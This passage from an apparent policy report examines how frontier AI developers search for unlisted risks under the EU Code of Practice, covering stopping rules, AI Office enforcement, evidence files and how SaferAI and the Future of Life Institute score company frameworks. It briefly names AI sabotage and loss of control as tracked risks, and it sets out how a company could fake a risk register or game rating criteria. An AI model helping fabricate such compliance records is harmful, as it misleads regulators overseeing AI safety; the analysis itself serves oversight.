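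One in ten is a loose limit for anything dangerous, and the method, like Good-Turing, doesn't account for severity. It also requires test tasks to resemble real use, or to differ from it in a known way, which a developer can't ensure for customers it does not yet have. The guarantee covers the system as tested, so a new model version needs a new count.

Other researchers estimate how often a known behaviour will appear at a scale too large to test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test question was to produce a given harmful output, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

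In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them when asked once, but to 74 per cent when asked 10,000 times. They then reduced the number of samples needed to estimate these risks by a factor of 10 to 20, by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of each model and correcting for the difference.

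Both methods need someone to define the harm first, so neither can show that a search for unlisted risks is complete. They are useful once the search has found something. If a tester sees a chatbot suggest halving a dose in one test, a forecast can help the company judge whether to expect one such answer a year or a thousand a day.

### A rule that combines yield, diversity and severity

Potts and colleagues call it an open question how much risk analysis is enough, and no formula answers it for AI. A company can still adopt a rule that is hard to satisfy by searching narrowly. For example, it could stop after two consecutive rounds of searching in which 20 working days produce at most two new candidate risks, none of them severe. The groups running the two rounds would not have seen the existing list of risks, and they would use different sources and come from different professions. A risk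 could count as severe if the harm might kill people or be irreversible. The table gives a hypothetical example of such a search.

| Round | Searchers and starting point | New candidates | Severe | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety staff, with published taxonomies | 31 | 4 | Continue |
| 2 | The same staff, with incident records | 9 | 1 | Continue |
| 3 | The same staff, combining entries | 2 | 0 | Low yield, but from the same people, so bring in others |
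| 4 | Pharmacists and bank supervisors, writing private lists | 11 | 2 | Continue |
| 5 | Outside testers exploring the model | 2 | 1 | Low yield, but one severe risk, so continue |
| 6 | Electricity and fraud specialists | 1 | 0 | First quiet round |
| 7 | Teachers and social workers, with complaints from users | 2 | 0 | Second quiet round, so stop |

A company that stopped after the first round with two or fewer new candidates would have stopped after round 3 and missed 16 candidates, three of them severe. The seven rounds take 140 working days, which is a small effort for a frontier developer.

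The rule needs a separate check for severe risks that only one group found, like the gravest risks in the warfarin study. If most of the severe risks were each found by only one group, other groups could easily add more. The company should then run another round on the fields those risks came from, even after two quiet rounds.

The company should set these numbers in advance, along with its criteria for acceptable risk. Two new candidates per round is an arbitrary limit, but a published limit is harder to relax than a general promise to search until returns diminish. If the release date arrives before the second quiet round, the company should treat the search as unfinished and postpone the release or restrict it, for example to a few customers whose use it can observe closely.

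## Showing a regulator that the search was done

A company that has met its own stopping rule still has to convince the AI Office, whose staff saw none of the work. The Code provides several documents for this purpose, but they cover accepted risks much better than risks the company considered and dropped.

### What a signatory reports and keeps

| Document | What it contains about the search | Who sees it | When |
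|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (Measure 1.1) | High-level description of the process | AI Office, unredacted | Within five business days of internal approval |
| Model Report (Measure 7.3) | How the company identified risks, and which it found | AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later |
| Model Report (Measure 7.5) | Material changes in the risk landscape | AI Office | By release |
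| Internal records (Measure 10.1) | Processes and key decisions | AI Office | On request |
| Published summaries (Measure 10.2) | High-level results | Anyone | Only if publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk |

Measure 7.3 requires a signatory to describe how it identified risks of the five types in Appendix 1.1. This identification is the open-ended half of Measure 2.1, so a signatory that reported only on the four specified risks would omit something the European Commission's text requires. The signatory must also explain its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other products. In the payments example, the developer would disclose here that it expected a clerk to approve each payment.

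No clause expressly requires the list of candidate risks, but the report must contain the results of identification and "any information relevant to understanding them". The rejected candidates are arguably relevant, because a reader who sees only the accepted risks cannot tell whether the signatory rejected chatbot dependence after studying it or never thought of it. A signatory could reply that it has to justify only the risks that stem from its model. The AI Office could avoid this dispute by asking for the list.

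Measure 7.5 requires signatories to tell the Office if developing, selling or using their models materially changes the risk landscape. The four examples are all technical, such as a more efficient architecture or a model whose reasoning has become harder for people to read. However, the duty also covers use, so if a developer learned that thirty banks had handed their payments to its agents, it should probably report this. The Office could then use that report to prompt all the other companies to consider the same risk.

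The Office may receive the description of the search after the model is on sale. If the Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can send an interim report and deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late. The interim report must include the reasons for going ahead and the changes in the risk landscape, but it need not describe how the signatory identified risks.

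Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the "processes, measures, and key decisions" in their risk assessment so that they can show them to the Office. Dropping a candidate risk should count as a key decision. But the duty to keep documents for ten years follows a list of technical descriptions, and it is doubtful whether it covers decisions. Signatories may also leave the information scattered and compile it only when the Office asks, which saves work but makes it hard to tell whether a record was made at the time or reconstructed later.

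The Code handles changes to the process better. When a signatory updates its framework, Measure 1.3 requires a change log that explains how and why. OpenAI removed a search for unknown risks from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. A signatory that made the same change to the framework it sends to the AI Office would have to give its reasons.

Commitment 8 covers who is responsible for risks and what resources they have. A company can satisfy Measure 8.1 by following a model arrangement in which executives such as the head of product own the risks. Those executives may also control the release date. The arrangement also includes an executive for support and monitoring, who must not run research or product development, so a search team would be more independent if it reported to that person. Measure 8.2 requires appropriate staff, money, computing power and access to information. A report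 on Commitment 8 that the European Commission published in October 2026 gives a detailed checklist for dividing responsibilities and covers resources in less depth. Resources probably matter more for the search, because a company can name a responsible executive without giving her any staff to do the work.

Measure 8.3, on risk culture, suggests some useful evidence, such as anonymous surveys on whether staff feel able to raise concerns, and proof that the company acts on internal reports. If staff don't feel able to raise concerns and the company doesn't act on reports, an employee who read the pharmacy forum posts described earlier probably wouldn't report them.

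### Why "best practice" is a low standard

The Code's glossary defines three terms that determine how good a measure has to be. A measure is "appropriate" if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether it relies on best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. "Best practice" is what providers of these models accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and reduce that risk. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice.

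Best practice therefore depends on what a small group of companies accept. Suppose that at eight of ten providers, two lawyers spend an afternoon reading Appendix 1 and write reasons for keeping only the four specified risks. The other two providers convene expert panels and test their models without a fixed hazard in mind. The panels find more, but the lawyers' review is closer to what the group accepts. If the two providers later dropped their panels to save money, the standard would fall without anyone amending the Code. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists risk identification among the areas where the Code goes beyond current practice, so the usual practice was presumably already weak.

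Companies cannot easily lower the state of the art, because outside researchers also contribute to it. Published studies of Delphi panels, STPA and open-ended red teaming would still exist even if every provider stopped using those methods.

It is less clear that the higher standard applies to identification. The Code requires at least state-of-the-art methods for evaluating models and for modelling and estimating risks, but Measure 2.1 mentions neither standard. Two arguments support applying it anyway. First, the framework as a whole must be state of the art, and it has to describe the signatory's processes for assessing risk, which include identification. Second, under a recital, appropriate measures will often require the state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk, and a company can hardly rule out a risk it never looked for.

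A signatory might argue that a state-of-the-art framework is just a thorough document. The AI Office could settle the question through guidance, since signatories accept that they must read the chapter together with any guidance the Office issues on the Act. Meanwhile, under Measure 10.1, a company that relies on best practice must at least keep a written justification for choosing it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

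The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that the AI Office can demand documents and information, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrective measures. In serious cases, these measures can include withdrawing the model from the market.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for breaching the duties or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. The second ground may be more useful for risk identification, because nobody has defined how wide a search must be and it is therefore hard to prove that one was too narrow. It is easier to prove that a company wrote its risk register after the Office asked for it and presented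 it as earlier work.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. He describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. The requests, each titled "Simple request for information", show that the Office expects providers to have already checked whether their models fall under the rules, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. That article also covers incident reports and cybersecurity, so these questions do not necessarily show that the Office has begun to examine how companies search for risks.

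The Office has also launched tools for complaints and for whistleblowers, and a reporting channel for companies that build on the models. Mätzler adds that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The Office may learn more about compliance with this duty from whistleblowers than from formal requests, because an employee knows how long the workshop described in the Model Report actually lasted.

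Providers have longer, until 2 August 2027, to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Companies that have not signed the Code are still bound by Article 55. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the identification duty. Under the Act, a provider that relies on neither a code nor a harmonised standard has to show that it has other adequate means of complying. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that such a provider compare its own measures with the Code's, and warn that it may receive more requests for information. Meta therefore doesn't have to follow the three steps of Measure 2.1, but it would have to explain what it does instead.

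### What signatories have published

The public can see much less than the AI Office. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published in July, two days before enforcement began, states that the Preparedness Framework "sets out how we identify, evaluate, and manage serious risks". The framework explains how the company decides which risks to track, but neither document describes a process for finding risks that nobody has proposed.

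The Frontier Governance Framework, the company's public summary for the Code, comes closer. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The newer document describes a "holistic risk assessment process" that draws on internal research and signals and, where appropriate, feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and governments. The only results it names are the Code's four specified risks, and it does not identify which experts took part or what they proposed.

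The document also uses one definition of systemic risk for both European and Californian law. The definition gives California's thresholds for deaths and losses in a single incident as its examples of severe harm. It allows for other harms, but a team working from it would not readily think of people who slowly become dependent on a chatbot.

Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments has a short section on risk identification. The company writes that it "works to identify a wide spectrum of potential risks" and then lists what it has identified. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, covers the four specified risks and AI sabotage, and it studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity outside that framework. It explains how it assesses risks in more detail than OpenAI does, listing outside red teams that test for emergent capabilities, research on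 future risks, and risk reports every three to six months. But the page does not explain how a danger gets onto any of these lists. Staff can anonymously report breaches of the company's safety policy, though this channel would not obviously cover reports of dangers the policy omits.

Anthropic should publish more by its own standard, because it argued in its statement on the Code that transparency rules should hold companies accountable for documenting how they identify risks.

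Meta did not sign the Code, but its framework is more specific on this point than either signatory's, since it commits the company to periodic workshops to identify new catastrophic outcomes. The signatories may have described similar work in the unredacted versions they give the AI Office. Publishing more would not be difficult, since METR (2025) has released a public-domain sample framework that any company can adapt. It is based mainly on the Code and makes risk identification the first part of the assessment.

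### How the EU checks online platforms

The EU already has some experience of checking whether companies have looked for systemic risks. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must identify the systemic risks that stem from their services. As in the Code, they must cover certain risks: illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, health, minors and well-being. They must repeat the assessment every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks.

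The main difference is that an independent firm, paid by the platform, audits its compliance every year and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. For either of the last two, the firm must recommend changes, and the platform has a month to adopt a report on how it will respond. Edited versions of the risk assessments and audits eventually become public. The Code requires outside evaluators to test the model for identified risks, but it does not require anyone outside the company to examine how the company identified those risks.

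The Commission's audit rules show what such an examination could cover. Auditors look at which sources a platform used to identify risks, how it collected the information, whether it relied on scientific insights, and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. An auditor could ask an AI developer the same questions. In the chatbot example, the auditor could ask whether the company had spoken to any isolated users before deciding that they were not at risk.

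A missing search is easier for a regulator to detect than a shallow one. In April 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok for launching a programme that rewarded people in France and Spain for watching videos. TikTok had not assessed the risks first, and the Commission only had to ask for the assessment. Within four months TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU.

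In July 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that the risk assessment by Temu, an online marketplace, was inaccurate because it relied on general information about the industry instead of details of Temu's own marketplace. The Commission supported this with a mystery shopping exercise, which found that shoppers were very likely to come across illegal products such as unsafe baby toys. The AI Office could use its power to evaluate models in a similar way. Its staff could pose as pharmacy customers for a month and, if the chatbot kept suggesting lower doses, ask the company where this danger appears in its register.

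Critics of the first audit reports, which appeared in late 2024, complained that auditors had often judged platforms against benchmarks the platforms had defined themselves, and that some auditors gave no opinion on duties the Commission was already investigating. The first problem would be worse for an AI developer's auditor, because there are no agreed benchmarks for a good search.

### An evidence file and how to fake it

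A signatory could prepare for such questions by keeping five kinds of evidence together, some of which are much easier to fake than others.

| Evidence | How a company could fake it | How easily | How the Office could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk register, including rejected candidates | Ask a language model for 300 candidates and reasons to reject them | Very easily | Question staff about entries chosen at random |
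| Search log | Invent sessions, or record an hour as a day | With some effort | Compare it with calendars, invoices and test transcripts |
| Team composition | List experts who joined a single call | Easy to exaggerate, hard to invent | Telephone the experts |
| Changes made because of findings | Credit the search with a change already planned | With difficulty | Compare the date of the finding with earlier product plans |
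| Outside review | Choose a friendly reviewer and set a narrow task | With some effort | Read the reviewer's contract and full report |

The changes a company made because of its search are the strongest evidence that it searched, since they cost money and leave traces outside the safety team. If the developer of the payment agents required its customers to prove that they could restore an earlier version within an hour, those customers have copies of the contract. But a careful search may find nothing that calls for a change, and requiring changes would only lead companies to make trivial ones.

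The register is the easiest item to fake, but also the most important, because only it shows which candidate risks the company rejected. The Office can make faking riskier by checking a random sample of entries. Suppose a register contains 300 rejected candidates and nobody did any work on 30 of them. If an official picks 20 at random and asks to speak to whoever rejected each one, the chance of picking at least one of the 30 is about 89 per cent. At half a day per entry, this takes ten working days for one company, or 150 for fifteen.

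To let the AI Office detect backdating, a company can run its register through a program that computes a short code from the file, and send the Office only that code each month. Changing a single word in the register produces a different code. If AI agents cause a blackout in September and the company claims that the danger was already on its list in March, the Office can recompute the code from the March file and check whether it matches the one it received. The company reveals nothing confidential until the Office has a reason to look. A match proves only that the file existed in March, not that the company searched for risks, since a language model could have written the file.

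A regulator can better test substance by following one finding through the whole file. In the payments example, the file might show that a bank supervisor proposed the risk to the expert panel in March, two other members reviewed it in April, the company accepted it as systemic in May, and the contract with the software firm changed in June. To fake this, a company would need matching records from a public official, two outside experts, its own managers and a customer.

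The Office can also compare companies, which raters who see only published documents cannot do. If six developers of similar models have considered the risk of agents withholding electricity and a seventh does not list it even among its rejected candidates, the Office can ask the seventh why. That developer may have a good reason, such as having no customers in the energy market.

### Whether this only rewards paperwork

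One objection is that this approach favours companies that write good reports over those that search thoroughly for risks. Martino Lena argues that a provider can meet the Code's requirements while disclosing little, because the Code lets providers define what is relevant. She adds that companies can present judgements as technical facts. For example, when OpenAI tested Astra's capabilities, it counted the model's refusals as successes. This is a cautious and defensible choice, but the published results don't show whether it was a choice or a technical necessity.

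She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where a provider has to make such a choice. The Office would not prescribe the answers, but each provider would state what it chose and why, so that officials could see which companies were consistent outliers. For risk identification, the entries might include how the company interprets "specific to high-impact capabilities", when it stops searching and who can drop a candidate risk. This would improve on free-form descriptions, though a company could still fill in the taxonomy thoughtlessly.

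The objection is weaker when the work itself produces the evidence. A panel has to record its scores to use them, and testers have to save transcripts to read them. In the earlier examples, the expert panel took 120 working days and the seven rounds of searching took 140. If filing the results added a tenth to that time, that would be 26 days a year. The Code also allows less documentation for smaller risks, so a company does not need to explain at length why a combination such as electricity markets and wild animals is unlikely.

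Records can also make people less candid. An engineer who knows that a court or journalist may read the register has a reason to leave out an alarming idea, and a lawyer has a reason to advise her to do so. The Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it gives no similar assurance about listing a possible risk. The AI Office could add one in guidance. The guidance would not bind a court in a damages case, but it would remove companies' fear that their regulator will hold a long register against them.

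Written records omit some things that matter about a search, such as whether anyone in the room took the pharmacist seriously. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies. Those teams could sit in on a panel or watch testers report their findings. The Office could not keep staff at fifteen companies all year, but its officials could choose the sessions themselves and attend at short notice.

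## How outside raters score the search

Unlike the AI Office, raters outside government cannot question a company's staff or pick entries from its risk register, so they score what the company has published. SaferAI has the most detailed scoring system for the open-ended search. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes a broader index that borrows SaferAI's categories.

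### SaferAI's method

In the study described earlier, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the Seoul summit to publish them. They used 65 criteria in four groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Each group counts for a quarter of the total score.

A framework scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each criterion. It scores 0 if it does not mention the subject, 10 if it barely acknowledges it, and 50 if it gives decent information but leaves important gaps. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two other researchers then checked all the scores for consistency, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. SaferAI published its reasons for every score, with quotations from the frameworks.

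The raters looked only at the frameworks. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also counted other public documents, such as research papers, but this favoured large companies, which publish more, and a paper may describe something a company did only once. Because a framework is supposed to commit a company in advance, "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". The criteria draw on practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. SaferAI deliberately set them well above current practice in AI, so low scores are expected.

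### What full marks for the search would take

For full marks on criterion 1.2, a company must commit to an internal process dedicated to finding unknown risks before it releases a frontier model. The process may look for new kinds of harm or for new routes to a listed harm. The company's framework must state what resources, time and access the internal team will have and explain why they are adequate. It must also state what expertise the work needs and explain how the team meets that need. The company must make the same commitments for an external team.

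Criterion 1.3.2.2 requires any findings from testers to lead to new risk modelling. For example, if a pharmacist discovers that a chatbot suggests halving a dose, staff would also revisit their scenarios for other medical advice. Criterion 3.2.4 covers the period after release and requires a structured process for identifying new risks, reasons to expect it to work, and a way to feed the results back into the risk models.

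| Criterion | Points out of 100 | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2.1 Internal search before release | 3.5 | Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA 10%; the other nine 0% |
| 1.2.2 Outside search before release | 1.5 | Amazon 10%; the other eleven 0% |
| 1.3.2.2 Findings lead to new risk modelling | 0.6 | NVIDIA 10%; the other eleven 0% |
| 3.2.4.1 Search after release | 0.625 | Meta and Cohere 50%; G42 25%; the other nine 10% or less |
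| 3.2.4.2 Later findings change the risk models | 0.625 | Meta 75%; G42 25%; the other ten 10% or less |

The points come from SaferAI's weights. Criterion 1.2 is 20 per cent of risk identification, which is 25 per cent of the total, so it is worth 5 points. Its internal part gets 70 per cent of those, or 3.5 points. Criterion 3.2.4 is 10 per cent of a section that makes up half of risk treatment, which is also 25 per cent of the total, so it is worth 1.25 points.

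The five rows are worth 6.85 points together, and no company earned a full point. Meta came closest, earning about 0.8 for its workshops on new catastrophic outcomes. Its two scores for the period after release average 63 per cent. SaferAI did not score Meta higher because Meta doesn't define how often the workshops take place, and because the process triggers only when a model can carry out a whole threat scenario. Cohere scored 50 per cent for continuous monitoring that mostly concerns security flaws.

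### What the weights reward

The median company scored 16 per cent for risk identification overall. OpenAI led with 32 per cent because it scored 63 per cent on classifying known risks, even though it scored zero on unknown ones.

SaferAI also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. For risk identification it is 47 per cent, made up of about 25 points for known risks, about 20 for risk modelling and only 2, out of a possible 20, for unknown risks. Such a company would still have almost no commitment to search for risks beyond its list. Full marks for unknown risks (criterion 1.2) would raise its score to about 65 per cent.

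Known risks are worth 10 points of the total, twice as many as unknown ones. The known risks on SaferAI's checklist are cyber attack, the four kinds of weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control. A company can earn most of the 10 points by covering these and dividing loss of control into narrower risks, or by giving strong reasons for each omission. The checklist is nearly the same as the EU Code's four specified risks, so a signatory can earn most of these points through the part of its duty that covers those four risks.

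Companies trying to raise their scores would sensibly start there. But five points are still worth having. A dedicated risk committee of managers, for example, earns less than 1.6 points. Microsoft, in sixth place with 18 per cent, would rise to fourth with full marks on criterion 1.2.

Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI would have scored higher if it had kept its 2023 commitment to look for unknown categories of risk. Half marks for an internal search would have added 1.75 points. OpenAI scored 33 per cent and Anthropic 34, so keeping the commitment would probably have put OpenAI first.

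The ranking has evidently not been enough of an incentive, likely in part because a point or two is a small reward for taking on the legal risk of a written promise. SaferAI accepts that detailed commitments can create legal exposure, but argues that the frameworks exist to hold companies to account.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. Seven independent experts, including computer scientists and governance specialists, graded the companies from A to F in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. For the safety frameworks domain, the institute uses SaferAI's four groups as its indicators, and SaferAI supplied some of the evidence, but the panel did all the grading.

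The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. If an expert had weighted them equally, risk identification would have counted for 1/24 of a company's overall score, or about 4 per cent. If unknown risks made up a fifth of that, as they do in SaferAI's system, the search would have counted for less than 1 per cent, and a company could have dropped it without visibly changing its overall grade.

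For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. SaferAI had placed Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to the narrower focus of their own assessment, since other raters also give credit for research and model documentation. Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments on risk modelling and monitoring, while Google DeepMind's used more phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

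Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- for frameworks, although the Future of Life Institute says neither has published one. The institute says these grades largely reflect Chinese regulation.

The index's risk assessment domain covers tests that companies have carried out, including trials of whether a model helps people cause harm, testing by outsiders before release, and rewards for reporting flaws. But none of its six indicators directly measures whether anyone explored the model without a hazard in mind. An expert would have to look for evidence of that in the description of the outside tests.

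For a late 2025 edition of its ratings, the Future of Life Institute gave reviewers an evidence sheet with a row on unknown risks. The entry for OpenAI lists adversarial testing, red teaming and rewards for finding "unknown vulnerabilities" in its corporate, research and product systems. Most of that is about security. These methods may find an unknown flaw that lets hackers into a company's servers, but theft by hackers is already a listed risk. SaferAI gave OpenAI's framework 0 per cent on this criterion.

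The sheet also lists Meta's workshops in the row on unknown risks, whereas SaferAI credited them only under monitoring after release. If SaferAI had given the workshops 50 per cent as an internal search, they would have earned 1.75 points, more than twice what they earned under monitoring. SaferAI's reading is defensible because Meta does not promise a workshop before each release. But a company could earn the higher score by running the same workshop a few weeks earlier, without learning anything more.

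Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a different kind of rubric in 2024. It has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators. The criteria cover whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can check. The search for unlisted risks is not a separate criterion, so a rater would have to consider it as part of a framework's robustness. Alaga and colleagues suggest applying the rubric through surveys, Delphi studies and audits. This is an advantage because an auditor with access to the company could find out whether a search took place.

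### How far to trust the scores

A company that scores 0 per cent on criterion 1.2 may still carry out open-ended searches for risks. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper and has since released Petri, the automated testing tool discussed earlier. Its May 2025 framework did not commit to such work, and SaferAI scored it 0 per cent because outsiders could not tell whether the 2022 exercise was a lasting practice or a single experiment.

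Raters can also make the opposite error, because a company may not follow its framework. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) pointed to a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practices. Raters cannot tell whether a company follows its framework just by reading it more carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because no standardised external audits exist.

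Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they score whether a process is present, not how good it is. A framework might therefore score well if it described only the first three rounds of the earlier seven-round search, all done by the same safety staff, and added a page on their qualifications.

Scores also depend on how a rater reads a sentence. Amazon received 10 per cent for describing its red teamers as "critical in surfacing early insights into emerging critical capabilities". Google DeepMind received 0 per cent on the same criterion, although it promises in its framework to "continue to assess whether there are other risk domains", which seems closer to an open-ended search. Presumably the raters wanted some sign of a process before release, and Amazon at least mentioned people who do the testing. Another rater could reasonably have reversed the two scores.

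Such judgements matter for the ranking at the top, where Anthropic led OpenAI by only one point. Moving a company from 25 to 50 per cent on the internal search adds almost 0.9 points. The judgements affect the main finding much less. If SaferAI had given every company 25 per cent on criterion 1.2, none would have gained more than 1.25 points, and the industry would still have looked weak.

Neither rater publishes how much its scorers disagreed. SaferAI's reviewers discussed the scores until they mostly agreed, and the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. It would be informative if two people scored the same frameworks separately and published both sets of results. They would probably agree on a criterion where nearly every score is 0 or 10 per cent, but they might not once companies write longer commitments.

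SaferAI also helped write one of the frameworks it scored, that of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, and disclosed this in the study. G42 came third overall and scored best in governance, including 90 per cent for its risk committee and 90 per cent for external audits. Its governance may be good, but an adviser who knows the criteria can also help a company word its framework to satisfy them. G42 averaged only 7 per cent on unknown risks, so there is no sign of favouritism there. The simplest safeguard would be for someone outside SaferAI to score G42's framework.

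### Scores for documents that have changed

SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced it on 24 February, after the assessment had closed. The new policy includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, regular Risk Reports and rules on who reviews those reports externally. It also drops the company's promise to pause unilaterally if it cannot put adequate safeguards in place. The research organisation GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explains that Anthropic's main justification was that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do.

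Anthropic's score could rise or fall. SaferAI's criterion on halting development is worth 3.25 points, and the old policy, version 2.2, received half of them. Losing those 1.6 points would put Anthropic behind OpenAI, but better external review could offset some of the loss. Neither change directly affects criterion 1.2, on which the old policy scored zero.

Meta has also replaced the framework that SaferAI scored. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with more detail on risk identification and threat modelling, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the index. The institute also reports that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The scores in the published study describe the policies in force when SaferAI assessed them, so a quoted score should include the framework version and the date.

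SaferAI now keeps its method fixed so that readers can follow each company from one version to the next. But if a company's score has fallen since the 2024 ratings, the narrower evidence may be the only reason.

### Earning the points without a search

A company could raise its score on criterion 1.2 quickly. The table shows three commitments a company could include in its framework and the score each might receive on SaferAI's scale.

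| Commitment | Likely score | What a rater still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| "We may test for emerging risks." | 10% | Whether anyone ever does |
| "Before each frontier release, we will look for risks outside our listed categories." | 25% to 50% | Who looks, for how long and with what access |
| "Before each frontier release, six staff and four outsiders, including a pharmacist and a bank supervisor, will each spend 15 days exploring a version without safeguards. We chose 15 days because earlier exercises found little after the tenth." | 75% to 90% | Whether the exercises took place, and what happened to the findings |

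If scored at 90 per cent, the last commitment would earn 4.5 points and raise a median company's score from 18 to 22.5. Whoever writes the commitment needs to know only what the criterion contains, which SaferAI publishes. The score would not change if the company then gave the ten people two days instead of 15.

Publishing the criteria is still the right choice because it shows companies that want to improve what to do and lets outsiders check the raters' reasoning. A specific false promise is also riskier for a company than a vague one, because the pharmacist can tell a journalist that nobody ever called her, and an attorney general can compare 15 days with two.

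Raters could reduce the problem by giving no more than 50 per cent for a promise alone. To score higher, a company would have to publish some results of its latest search: how many working days it took, how many candidate risks it produced, how many the company dropped, and why it dropped at least one of them. SaferAI already gives some credit for outside verification on other criteria, so this would fit its method. A company that searched and found nothing new should be able to earn the same marks; otherwise it would have a reason to invent a discovery.

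The Future of Life Institute could ask companies for the same information directly. Its 35-question survey already covers testing by outsiders before release and those testers' financial ties to the company. It could also ask how many days in the past year staff explored models without a set category, and what the company added to its list of risks as a result. Five of the nine companies answered the 2026 survey, and the institute published their replies in full. It does not verify the replies, but former employees can read them and could notice false answers.
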